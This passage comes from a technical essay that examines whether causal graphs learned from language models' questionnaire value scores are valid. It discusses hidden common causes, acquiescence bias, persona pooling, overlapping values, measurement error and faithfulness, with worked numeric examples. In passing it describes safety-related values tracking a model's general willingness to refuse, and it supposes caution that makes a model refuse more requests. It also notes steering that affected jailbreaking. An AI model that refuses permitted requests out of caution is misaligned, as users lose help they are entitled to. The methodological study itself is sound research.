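The 47.1% may somewhat overstate support for the single-cause view, because using one summary score per questionnaire discards any narrower differences before the main analysis. Values also looked less one-dimensional than symptoms, since the items in Schwartz's survey needed three factors, while those in a standard anxiety inventory needed only one.

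Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension". Models that score high on it agree more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less readily with socially desirable ones. To test the link to feelings and bodily sensations, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. Answers to some items then varied less between models, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.864 with the original component. Human raters also judged 289 items on six properties, including inner-life content and social desirability. After adjustment for the other properties, both of these predicted how an item related to the component, social desirability more strongly. But all six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation among items, so most of what the component reflects is still unknown.

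A single dominant dimension isn't inevitable either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models, and its analysis found five factors.

The larger problem is that all of this variation is between models. A tendency that differs between models but stays constant within each one cannot make a single model's scores correlate. If one model always denied having feelings and another always claimed to have them, the difference would add a lot to Plisiecki and colleagues' component but nothing to a value graph of either model. Kang and colleagues' personas also have human names and jobs, so the question of whether an AI has experiences may rarely come up.

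Social desirability is a better candidate for a shared cause within one model, because some personas are nicer than others. It would raise Empathy, Understanding and Positive Coping together and lower Social Cynicism and Anxiety Disorder. Anyone with the released scores could check for that pattern of signs.

### Leaning towards one end of the scale

Response style is a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the question. Researchers can detect it by pairing forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who likes to agree will agree with both.

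In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this idea to 56 models and 20,993 people. For each personality trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to forward items with their average answers to reverse items. In people, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82, as they should if the answers mostly reflect the trait. In models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81. The researchers attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response style, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

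Kang and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, where a similar bias exists. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this bias on more than 37,975 variations of questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models in those tests leaned towards "no" in English, but its own results show that the direction depends on the model.

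A constant lean towards "yes" cannot produce correlations within one model. A persona or SAE feature would have to change the lean, which seems quite possible when the researchers multiply a feature by 100. The effect on each value's score would then depend on how its questions are worded. If "yes" favours the value on a share p of its questions, and every answer shifts by d towards "yes", the score changes by (2p − 1)d. With d = 0.2, the score rises by 0.12 when p = 0.8, stays the same when p = 0.5, and falls by 0.12 when p = 0.2. Two values could therefore seem to support or oppose each other purely because of how their questions are worded.

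Kang and colleagues' Achievement example doesn't fit this account, because steering changed one of Gemma's answers from no to yes and the other from yes to no. But the example covers only one feature and two questions. Counting the forward and reverse questions for all 17 values would show how much response style could explain.

Subtracting each row's average score, as Schwartz recommends for surveys of people, would not solve the problem for causal discovery. Suppose that 17 equally variable values have nothing in common except a general level. Subtraction removes that level but forces the scores in each row to add up to zero, so every pair correlates at −1/16, or about −0.06. With 2,525 rows, the test also detects these correlations as dependences, so subtraction only replaces spurious positive relationships with spurious negative ones.

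### The persona as a cause

Studies of synthetic survey respondents come closer to the data behind a value graph, because they give many personas to the same model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. They also changed one field at a time while keeping the others fixed. Changing the role shifted answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations and changing education by 0.33, but changing gender shifted them by only 0.06. Since the researchers made the changes themselves, this is good evidence that persona details cause changes in the scores.

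The same study's results give reason for caution about inferring causal paths from such scores. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran mediation analyses, which estimate whether one variable affects another through a third. On four of seven paths where the human data showed no indirect effect, the models' data showed a significant one. The researchers call the models' answers "over-coherent", meaning more consistent with one another than people's answers are. One plausible reason is that the persona influences many of the answers at once.

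In some systems, a shared influence accounts for most of the variation. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 52–85% of the variance in "decision models", which it distinguishes from text-generating language models. A respondent's profile mostly set one general level for all of their answers. Text-generating models kept more of the human structure. On a measure where 1 means identical factors, the typical text-generating model scored 0.82, the decision models had medians between 0.39 and 0.79, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.97.

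Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, estimated networks of partial correlations within single models. The study concerns mental imagery, but its method is unusually close to that of a value graph. They combined 200 personas with five instructions about the ability to form mental images, from none to extremely vivid. On a questionnaire scored from 32 to 160, the average was 43.2 under the instruction to have no imagery and 141.3 under the most vivid one. They then pooled runs from these conditions, chosen so that the spread of scores resembled the human one, and estimated a network among the items. In people, the items formed clusters that partly matched the questionnaire's scenes or senses, but in most of the model networks all items fell into one cluster.

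Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that models lack the embodied experience that organises human imagery. A simpler explanation is that the instruction raised or lowered nearly every rating, and the network did not include the instruction as a variable. They could check this by drawing a separate network for each instruction.

### Post-training

Post-training might explain why a model has a shared direction for a persona to move along. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, on 43,960 questions that each involve a choice between two values. Values related to safety rose during training on example answers and fell during the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Many of these changes correlated with the model's general willingness to refuse requests. When the researchers rewrote the test so that neither the questions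 nor the model answers used for scoring involved refusals, the correlation weakened but did not disappear. The activation vectors for different values also shared a large component.

In a value graph for one finished model, the missing variable would be the current strength of a component the values share, which a persona or an amplified feature can change. Post-training isn't that variable, because it is constant within the model. If most value vectors contain a "safe versus unsafe" component, changing that component's strength will move many values without any of them affecting another.

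### What the PC algorithm does with one hidden cause

Suppose that one hidden factor affects all 17 value scores, that no value affects another, and that each score has a loading of 0.7, meaning that it correlates at 0.7 with the factor. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Holding the factor itself fixed would make every pair independent. The algorithm doesn't have the factor, so it can only condition on other value scores, which are imperfect measures of it. For one other score, the partial correlation is (r − r²)/(1 − r²), which simplifies to r/(1 + r). Repeating the step k times gives

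r/(1 + kr)

With r = 0.49, the partial correlation shrinks as follows. The last column gives roughly how many independent rows are needed for a sample partial correlation equal to the true one to pass the 5% test.

| Other values held fixed | Partial correlation | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.329 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 570 |
| 15 | 0.059 | 1,130 |

The algorithm can condition on only 15 other values, so the smallest partial correlation it can reach is 0.059. With 2,525 independent rows, the threshold for keeping an edge is about 0.039. If the sample correlations are accurate, the algorithm therefore keeps all 136 edges.

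The algorithm also cannot direct any of the edges. It can identify a collider only where two values have no edge between them, and here every pair has one. Its other rules need an existing arrow to start from. The equivalence class therefore contains one graph for each possible ordering of the 17 values, about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ in total. All of these graphs are wrong, because no value in the example affects any other.

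### What missing edges would show

Supporters of the value graph can reasonably reply that a single strong factor should have left nearly every pair of values connected, so it is an unlikely explanation if the algorithm deleted most of the edges in Kang and colleagues' data. The number of edges in the skeleton, the graph before the algorithm adds directions, is therefore important evidence.

The published drawings don't show how many edges the algorithm kept, because of the transitive reduction. If the algorithm had kept all 136 edges and the software had directed them by the order of the values in the table, this reduction would leave a single chain of 16 arrows, which would look sparse even though the algorithm had deleted nothing. Branches in a drawing show that some edges were missing, since two values with no directed route between them cannot have had an edge. Rerunning the released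 code would give the full count.

A sparse skeleton would also be consistent with several hidden causes. Suppose that a persona's job affects Security and Conformity, its personality type affects Conformity and Benevolence, and the researchers choose job and type independently. Security and Benevolence are then unrelated, but each correlates with Conformity. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example, where both values raised Conformity, so the algorithm draws the same two arrows even though neither value affects Conformity here.

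### Pooling personas and features

Kang and colleagues did not give the algorithm variables for the 101 roles and 25 SAE features that produced its rows of data. Both can change many scores, so leaving them out creates hidden common causes even if the model has no general factor.

A single feature can produce an edge this way. Suppose that, within each feature condition, Security and Conformity are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. One of the 25 features raises both values by 0.5, and the others affect neither. This adds 0.25 × (1/25) × (24/25) = 0.0096 to the covariance and to each variance. The pooled correlation is then 0.0096/(0.09 + 0.0096), or about 0.10, which is more than twice the threshold.

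Pooling also makes the threshold too low, because rows with the same persona or feature are not independent. If only the persona mattered, each persona's 25 rows would be copies of one another, and the table would have only 101 independent rows. Sample correlations between unrelated values would typically be off by about 0.10, but the algorithm would still use a threshold of 0.039, so it would find a dependence about 70% of the time instead of 5%. If only the feature mattered, there would be 25 independent rows and the rate would be about 85%. The true rate lies between 5% and these extremes, depending on how much of the variation is specific to each row.

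The same errors can also remove edges. In the one-factor example with 101 independent rows, about a quarter of the tests that condition on 15 other values would fall below the threshold by chance. So the supporters' reply holds only if the skeleton stays sparse when the analysis accounts for repeated personas and features. The study that found five factors accounted for repetition by weighting each of a model's 15 runs by 1/15, so that 25 models counted as 25 cases. For a value graph, the analyst could repeatedly resample whole personas and whole features and record how often each edge remains.

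### Allowing hidden causes with FCI

The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm starts much like PC but does not assume causal sufficiency. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) describes the marks in FCI's output. An ordinary arrow from A to B means that A causes B, directly or through other variables. A double-headed arrow means that an unmeasured factor causes both. A circle at the end of an edge means that the data do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a plain tail.

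In the job and personality example, FCI would put arrowheads at Conformity and circles at the other ends of the edges. The arrowheads correctly imply that Conformity does not cause Security or Benevolence, while the circles leave open whether those two values cause Conformity or share hidden causes with it.

FCI can sometimes establish a causal effect from questionnaire scores alone. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) describes a four-variable pattern that allows this. Suppose that Security and Benevolence are independent, that each correlates with Conformity and Tradition, and that each becomes independent of Tradition given Conformity. Assuming faithfulness, Conformity must then cause Tradition, and no hidden cause can affect both. If a hidden cause did affect both, Conformity would be a collider between Security and that cause, so conditioning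 on Conformity would make Security and Tradition dependent.

This would be a valuable result, but it requires a pair of unrelated values, and with a general factor every pair is related. In the one-factor example, FCI would return 136 edges with a circle at each end, which is uninformative but not false. FCI also doesn't correct for repeated personas, and Averin and colleagues warn that its more complex rules can amplify early testing errors.

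### Adding the role and feature as variables

Mooij and colleagues' joint causal inference framework uses the differences between conditions. The analyst adds context variables that describe how each row was produced, pools all the rows, and runs an algorithm such as FCI on the resulting table. Here the context variables would be the role and the SAE feature.

The framework lets the analyst rule out some arrows in advance. No value score can affect the role or feature, because the researchers set both before the model answered. If the choice of roles and features is unrelated to any other influence on the scores, there is also no hidden cause connecting them to the values. Kang and colleagues combined every role with every feature, which makes the two independent by design, so the analyst can leave out any arrow between them.

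Suppose that amplifying a feature raises Security and Conformity, but among rows with the same Security score, Conformity is independent of the feature. The feature then has no direct effect on Conformity. There is also no hidden common cause of Security and Conformity, because if there were, conditioning on Security would make Conformity depend statistically on the feature. Given faithfulness, the remaining explanation is that Security causes Conformity. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand which value the feature targets.

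The method needs features that affect some values only through other values. If a persona acts directly on all 17 values, holding one value fixed will not make the persona independent of another, so the persona can't help determine the direction of the edge between those two values. SAE features look more promising because each changes about four values on average, according to the published figures.

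The choice of context variables also needs care. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of plants receives sugar dissolved in water and the other receives nothing. An analyst who records only the sugar may conclude that it makes plants grow, even if the water was responsible. Similarly, each persona has a name, a gender and a job as well as a personality type, and an analyst who records only the type could attribute the effects of the others to it. Treating the whole persona as one variable avoids this problem but requires a lot of data, because the variable has 101 levels.

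Subtracting the average for each persona and feature would remove the hidden common causes, but it would also remove most of the variation that could reveal an effect. For example, if a persona raises Security and Security then raises Conformity, subtracting the persona's averages removes both changes.

### Finding hidden variables from groups of questions

Another approach tries to recover the hidden variables. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), by Ricardo Silva and colleagues, presents a method that groups measured variables by their hidden causes. It uses tetrad constraints, which are equalities between products of covariances. For four variables A, B, C and D, the products are AB × CD, AC × BD and AD × BC, where AB is the covariance of A and B. In a linear model, if one hidden variable causes all four, the three products are equal. If one hidden variable causes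 A and B and another causes C and D, in general only the last two are equal.

For example, if four questions each have a loading of 0.7 on a single shared cause, every correlation is 0.49 and every product is 0.24. If instead A and B measure Security, C and D measure Conformity, and the two hidden values correlate at 0.5, then with the same loadings, questions about different values correlate at only 0.245. The products are then 0.24, 0.06 and 0.06.

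Kang and colleagues' existing value scores would allow a quick version of this test. The 17 values form 2,380 sets of four. If a single hidden factor causes all the values, the three products of correlations should be equal in every set, apart from sampling error. In a causal chain of four values where each step has an effect of 0.6, the products are 0.36, 0.13 and 0.13. The products can also be equal when one measured value causes the other three, but then the PC algorithm should find that those three are independent conditional on the first. As before, the estimate of sampling error would have to account for repeated personas and features.

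Going further requires working with individual questions. The main requirement of the method in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) is that each measured variable has a single hidden cause and each hidden variable causes at least three measured ones. The 17 values have more than 20 questions each, which is plenty, but with random 40% sampling, any two questions on different values appear together in only about one row in six. The method also requires that answers don't affect one another or the hidden values, so the model should answer each question in a fresh prompt.

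Response style would violate the requirement of a single cause, because each answer would depend on both a general tendency to say yes and the value that the question measures. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) extends the approach to some cases in which indicators share more than one cause, and also looks for subsets of indicators that share only one. A tendency that affects every answer would leave few such subsets.

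If enough suitable questions remained, the method could show whether the 17 named values correspond to 17 hidden variables or to only three or four. It could then estimate the correlations among those variables and search for causal arrows between them. The result would usually still be an equivalence class of causal graphs, and a persona that moves several hidden values would confound it unless the analyst included the persona in the model.

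## Whether value scores can serve as variables in a causal graph

An arrow from Security to Conformity is meaningful only if the two values are distinct and "changing Security" describes one definite change. Data can support the arrow only if the scores also measure both values accurately and the relation between the values doesn't depend on how researchers ask about them.

### Values that overlap in meaning

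Two of the 17 values in Kang and colleagues' graphs are Empathy and Understanding. Empathising with someone partly means understanding how they feel, so a question about listening to a friend's troubles could count towards either. Suppose each score averages the answers to ten questions, three of the ten are the same in both lists apart from their wording, and all the other answers are unrelated and equally variable. The shared questions alone make the two scores correlate at 0.3. Conditioning on other values doesn't remove this correlation, so the PC algorithm keeps an edge between Empathy and Understanding.

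Steering would seem to confirm the edge, because anything that changes the answers to the shared questions changes both scores. If the held-out questions overlap in the same way, the edge will also do well in a forecasting test on new personas and questions.

Kang and colleagues can reply that GPT-4o drew its graph from the meanings of the value names, and that this graph predicted changes less accurately than their own. That is some evidence that overlap isn't the whole explanation. But GPT-4o was guessing causal directions between names, and the overlap that matters is between questions. A better test would be to measure how similar the questions are for each pair of values, then check whether the most similar pairs are the ones with edges. Researchers could also drop the questions that human judges assign to more than one value and run the algorithm again.

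Some values are parts of others. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to hold a value at a given strength, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", and scored the answers by ranking them against texts of known intensity. They also tried to steer some values through their constituents, for example by asking for caring and dependability to raise Benevolence. The results broadly matched those of asking for Benevolence directly, in direction and size. We would expect this if Benevolence consists of caring and dependability, but it could also happen if they are separate values that each strongly affect Benevolence.

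Suppose the Benevolence score is the average of a Caring score and a Dependability score. Raising Caring by one unit then raises Benevolence by half a unit, but by definition rather than by causation. It is impossible to raise Caring while holding both Dependability and Benevolence fixed, so in a graph with all three, an arrow from Caring to any other value has no meaning. The PC algorithm does not detect this problem. If Caring and Dependability are unrelated, it finds a collider and draws an arrow from each of them to Benevolence, even though colliders are normally the best evidence of causal direction in questionnaire data.

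According to Joshi and colleagues, no analysis can separate two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, if every change in the available data affects both. To separate the values Empathy and Understanding, researchers therefore need cases where Empathy changes and Understanding does not. One of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests that such cases can be hard to produce. When they asked for strong Universalism and strong rejection of Benevolence in the same prompt, Universalism usually prevailed and Benevolence moved towards neutral.

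The evidence is better for values that are less alike. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations, for each of ten values in six open models. Each probe learned from abstract descriptions of its value, but it also responded more strongly to stories about that value than to stories about the others, even when the story never named it. So the models represent these values differently. However, the ten include patriotism, curiosity, satiety and rest, which are much easier to tell apart than Empathy and Understanding.

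### One score and several ways to change it

Even a value that overlaps with no other can be a poor variable if its score is a sum of different components. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives the standard hypothetical example. Researchers find that total cholesterol is related to heart disease and recommend diets that change it. They don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table uses the paper's probabilities, with population shares calculated from the rates it gives for each component.

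| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets someone's total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 0.1 if the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if it produces the reverse. The average risk in the population is 0.48. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is 0.61, which neither treatment would produce. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because a trial of one drug would produce a clear result with no sign that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have produced a different one.

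A value score averaged over questions has the same structure. Each of Kang and colleagues' scores averages about six answers per row, so reversing one answer in the value's favour raises the score by a third. Their Achievement questions include one about continuing until everything is perfect and another about hanging around doing nothing. A persona that becomes more perfectionist might well become more anxious, while one that merely comes to dislike idleness might not, even if their Achievement scores rise by the same amount. The effect of Achievement on Anxiety Disorder would then depend on which answers changed, so a single arrow could not describe it.

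Ambiguity also undermines conclusions about what a value does *not* affect. In the cholesterol example, HDL causes one further disease and LDL another. The two diseases are unrelated, but both are related to total cholesterol, so a standard algorithm finds a collider at total cholesterol and infers that changing the total would affect neither disease. Yet a drug that works through HDL would affect the first. Spirtes and Scheines therefore replace "none" with "can't tell" in their list of effects once they allow for ambiguous manipulations. The same caution applies to value graphs, because predicting that non-descendants will stay the same depends on such inferences.

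The problem doesn't arise for every total. In a second version of the example, both mixtures that produce medium cholesterol carry a risk of 0.3, so it doesn't matter which one the doctor produces. As a result, among people with the same total, knowing the components doesn't help to predict heart disease. Researchers could run the same check on value scores. If answers to individual Achievement questions still predict Anxiety Disorder among rows with the same Achievement score, they should split the score before drawing arrows from it.

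### Psychological interventions and causal abstraction

Psychologists face a similar problem. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, distinguishes causes outside the mind, such as giving students feedback, from psychological causes, such as negative thoughts that make someone anxious. Researchers can control feedback directly, but an intervention on negative thinking is typically soft and "fat-handed", meaning it changes several variables at once. Psychological measurement is difficult, so researchers struggle to find out how many other variables the intervention changed. The interventionist definition of a cause requires holding those variables fixed, which researchers cannot easily do.

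By Eronen's distinction, it is easier to establish that a persona or an SAE feature affects a value score than that one value affects another, because researchers set the persona or feature themselves. Language models have some advantages over people as subjects, since a researcher can give the same model the same persona with and without a change, start afresh each time, and inspect the activations. Whether steering can change one value alone is a separate empirical question, but even with perfect access to the network, researchers would still need to establish which change in it counts as a change in Security.

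Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Here the detailed model is the computation inside the network, and the summary is the value graph. Its central requirement, the consistency condition, compares two ways of predicting a result:

1. Change the network's activations, run it, and compute the value scores from its answers.
2. Make the corresponding change to the value in the graph, and follow the arrows to the other scores.

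Value scores can serve as variables in a causal graph only if any two interventions that the graph is supposed to cover, and that count as the same change to a score, have the same effect on every other variable. For example, if two changes to the activations both count as raising Security by 0.2, they must have the same effect on Conformity. Total cholesterol fails this test, because two treatments that count as the same change lead to risks of 0.1 and 0.8.

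Naming a node after a value doesn't settle whether the value's score can serve as a causal variable. As *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) explains, a causal Bayesian network (a causal graph with probabilities attached) is a mathematical object that describes one distribution for the undisturbed system and others for the system under interventions. Someone still has to say which real operation each intervention stands for.

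Researchers can sometimes restore consistency by allowing fewer interventions. If every diet changed HDL and LDL in the same proportions, total cholesterol would be a good variable for predicting the effects of diets. Similarly, a value graph might be correct for one method of steering and wrong for another. The graph would still be useful to a developer who uses only the first method, but saying that it is correct for that method is a much weaker claim than saying that a single causal graph underlies the model's values.

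### Prompted values, built-in values and concrete choices

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the method matters. It compares values that a model expresses by default with values that it expresses because a prompt told it to. For each of 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations, the researchers collected answers with no system prompt and with one of 500 prompts that prioritised a value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they then subtracted the average activations for answers that did not express the value from the average for answers that did. This gave each value one vector for the default condition and another for the prompted one.

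The two vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions, and adding either one during a run made the model express the value more. But each vector also had a component that the other lacked. The component specific to prompting made models more compliant with instructions in general, and affected even translation and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its rules). The component specific to default values made the wording of answers more varied. Raising a model's Security with a prompt is therefore somewhat different from raising it through the model's default tendencies, even if the Security score rises by the same amount. Kang and colleagues combine data from role prompts and SAE steering, and treat every change in a score as a change in the same variable.

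Zhang and colleagues also found that steering with their probe directions changed how the models judged concrete events and which of two actions they chose, but not whether they judged an abstract description to be relevant to the value. The researchers take this to mean that abstract values work as "stable anchors". Part of the contrast may be a ceiling effect, since a description written to be about curiosity has little room to become more relevant to curiosity, while the tests with events used only cases where the model's initial judgment was not strong. The abstract task also tests comprehension more than priorities. Even so, a questionnaire that mixes abstract principles with concrete choices may average answers that respond differently to the same steering.

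### Stable rankings and unstable correlations

Several studies find that the ranking of a model's values is fairly stable. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the ranking under a neutral prompt with the ranking under personas. The rank correlation was 0.975 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.949 for Llama 3 8B and 0.900 for Llama 3 70B. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) measured five value dimensions with two sets of prompts, one from psychology and one designed to provoke unsafe answers. Each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average.

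Other researchers have deliberately changed the order. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied six methods, including direct instruction, persuasion and personas, to eight models from three families. Rankings changed much more readily in large models than in small ones, and describing a scenario was the most effective method. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a persona that gives only a name and a job is less likely to change a ranking than an argument aimed at it.

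A causal graph can describe a model's values even if their ranking changes. Learning the graph requires the value scores to vary, but the relations among them must be stable. A stable ranking is little evidence of stable relations. For example, Security could outrank Stimulation under every persona whether the two scores rose together or moved in opposite directions.

Rozen and colleagues found that the order of values resembled the human order under most prompts, with rank correlations often above 0.8, but the correlations among values varied much more. The table gives the distance between each model's map of values and the human map, for six models at two temperature settings. A distance of zero is a perfect match.

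| Prompt | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questionnaire | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| A name | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| A persona written by the model | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| One value to care about | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Only the last prompt gave a human-like arrangement in every model. Kang and colleagues' personas most resemble the prompts in the middle rows, for which Rozen and colleagues found that the arrangement varied a lot between models. Tang and colleagues found that correlations among values were more alike in large models from different families than in small models from the same family. Kang and colleagues' two models are both small, so their graphs may not generalize well to larger models.

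The strongest evidence for an orderly structure comes from prompts that name a value. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven models descriptions of people, such as one who "greatly values power", ran each prompt 100 times, and pooled the answers into simulated populations. The results ranged from 71.1 to 88.4 on a scale where 100 means that the model's map of values has the same shape as the human one. All seven models produced the circular arrangement of values in Schwartz's theory. A prompt that mentions only power therefore also changes the answers about Benevolence and Universalism, roughly as the theory predicts.

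This shows that the models have learned which values go together in people, but not that one of a model's values affects another, because the prompt may change all ten scores at once. The result also depends on how the ten prompts are weighted. When only the weights changed, the similarity for GPT-OSS-120B ranged from 72.4 to 79.0.

A change in the correlations between value scores does not by itself count against the value graph. Correlations depend on how much each variable varies in the sample, so they can change even when the causal effects do not. If a new set of personas differed more in Security, then Security and Conformity would correlate more strongly, even if each unit of Security still added 0.6 to Conformity. Researchers should therefore compare graphs instead. They could learn one graph from personas, another from prompts that name a value and a third from scenarios, then count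 the edges that appear in all three. If few did, a graph learned from one kind of prompt would describe that kind of prompt more than it described the model.

### How an inaccurate score creates a false edge

Value scores also contain error. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that models' answers vary when researchers repeat a question, so a single run is one draw from a distribution. Language models that judge the answers add further error. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating differed between judges for 48% of the texts, and rewording the prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. Ranking the texts against one another reduced these figures to 29% and 2.3 points. Rating error matters more for studies in which a model rates free answers than for Kang and colleagues' study, which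 mostly sorted answers into yes and no.

In causal discovery, random error can create spurious relations as well as hide real ones. In the chain Security → Conformity → Tradition, now with both effects equal to 0.6, Security and Tradition correlate at 0.36, and with perfect scores their partial correlation given Conformity is zero.

Now suppose that the Conformity score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance comes from Conformity and 30% from random error. Its correlations with the other two values shrink by a factor of √0.7, from 0.6 to 0.502. The correlation between Security and Tradition stays at 0.36, because error in the Conformity score doesn't affect it. The partial correlation is then

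(0.36 − 0.502²) / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.108/0.748 ≈ 0.14

Conditioning on an inaccurate Conformity score leaves part of the real Conformity free to vary, and that part still links Security to Tradition. The PC algorithm therefore keeps a false direct edge between them. Errors in the Security or Tradition score would not have this effect, since they shrink both terms of the numerator by the same factor. The last column of the table gives roughly how many independent rows are enough to make the false edge significant at the 5% level.

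| Reliability of the Conformity score | Partial correlation of Security and Tradition | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | none suffice |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 380 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 80 |

More data makes this mistake more likely. With 2,525 independent rows, the false edge would disappear only if the reliability were at least about 0.93.

Error in the Conformity score can also remove a correct arrow. In an earlier example, Benevolence was unrelated to Security and also raised Conformity, which allowed the algorithm to direct the edge from Conformity to Tradition. That step depended on Security and Tradition having no edge between them. When the Conformity score is inaccurate, the algorithm draws arrows from both Security and Benevolence to Tradition and leaves the edge between Conformity and Tradition undirected, even though Conformity is the only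 direct cause of Tradition.

Kang and colleagues don't report how reliable their scores are, but a standard formula gives a rough idea. If answers to two questions about the same value correlate at r, an average of k answers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With six answers and r = 0.28, this is 0.7. The actual reliability could be higher or lower, depending on r. Each row also uses a different random selection of questions, and some questions are easier to agree with than others, which adds error that the formula leaves out.

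### Remedies for measurement error

The simplest remedy is to ask more questions. With r = 0.28, using all of the roughly 15 questions available for building the graph would raise the reliability to about 0.85, and the false partial correlation would fall from 0.14 to 0.08. Reaching a reliability of 0.93 would take about 34 questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only the error from random variation in the answers, not the error from questions that measure the value badly.

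The analyst can also correct the correlations before running the algorithm, by dividing each one by the square root of the reliability. In the example, 0.502/√0.7 recovers the true 0.6, and the false edge disappears. But the correction requires an accurate estimate of reliability and errors that are uncorrelated across scores. If the analyst assumed a reliability of 0.8 when the truth was 0.7, a partial correlation of 0.07 would remain, which is enough to produce a false edge with 2,525 rows. A tendency to say yes would make the errors correlated, because it affects many scores at once. The significance test also has to account for the extra uncertainty from the correction.

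The methods that recover hidden variables from groups of questions do not require knowing the reliability in advance. However, they need enough questions that measure only one value, and there may be too few of these when values overlap as much as Empathy and Understanding do.

Longer questionnaires are probably the most practical choice, since models don't get tired. But questions that cover new aspects of Achievement may turn its score into a total, like total cholesterol, whose components have different effects. If the new questions only reword the old ones, the score becomes a precise measure of something narrower than Achievement.

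## Whether faithfulness holds for trained values

Even with perfectly accurate scores, the PC algorithm can draw a false arrow if the effects of one value on another cancel out. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs. It excludes the earlier example, in which Security lowers Tradition directly by 0.30 and raises it by the same amount through Conformity.

The standard defence is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. A direct effect of −0.30 cancels the indirect one, but −0.301 leaves a small correlation. If effect sizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this for linear models with normal noise in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, and Meek (2013) proved it for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*.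 In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) extended the result to many other distributions. They also showed that any small enough change to a faithful model leaves it faithful, and that every unfaithful model has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it.

These theorems don't show that cancellation is rare in practice. The effects in a real system may not be drawn at random from such a distribution, and in a language model they result from training.

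### Whether training could make effects cancel

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. A real number picked at random has zero probability of being rational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't pick numbers at random. Similarly, Andersen argues, systems that keep something in balance will often violate faithfulness. For example, when an open window lets cold air into a room, a thermostat turns up the heating and the temperature stays the same. The window affects the temperature by two routes that cancel out, so the data show no relation between the window and the temperature.

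Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of salts steady, so the salinity inside the animal is unrelated to the salinity outside it over the range in which it normally lives. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so natural selection favoured parameter values to which the theorems assign probability zero. As the philosopher Naftali Weinberger recounts, Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover argued that faithfulness is also likely to fail when a policymaker tries to make two causal paths cancel.

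Post-training could conceivably have the same result. Developers want models to be cautious, but they also want cautious personas to remain helpful. Suppose that caution makes a model refuse more requests, which lowers its helpfulness, and that training also teaches it to offer more safe alternatives when it is cautious, which raises it. If the two effects were equal in size, caution and helpfulness would be uncorrelated across personas, even though caution affects helpfulness by both routes.

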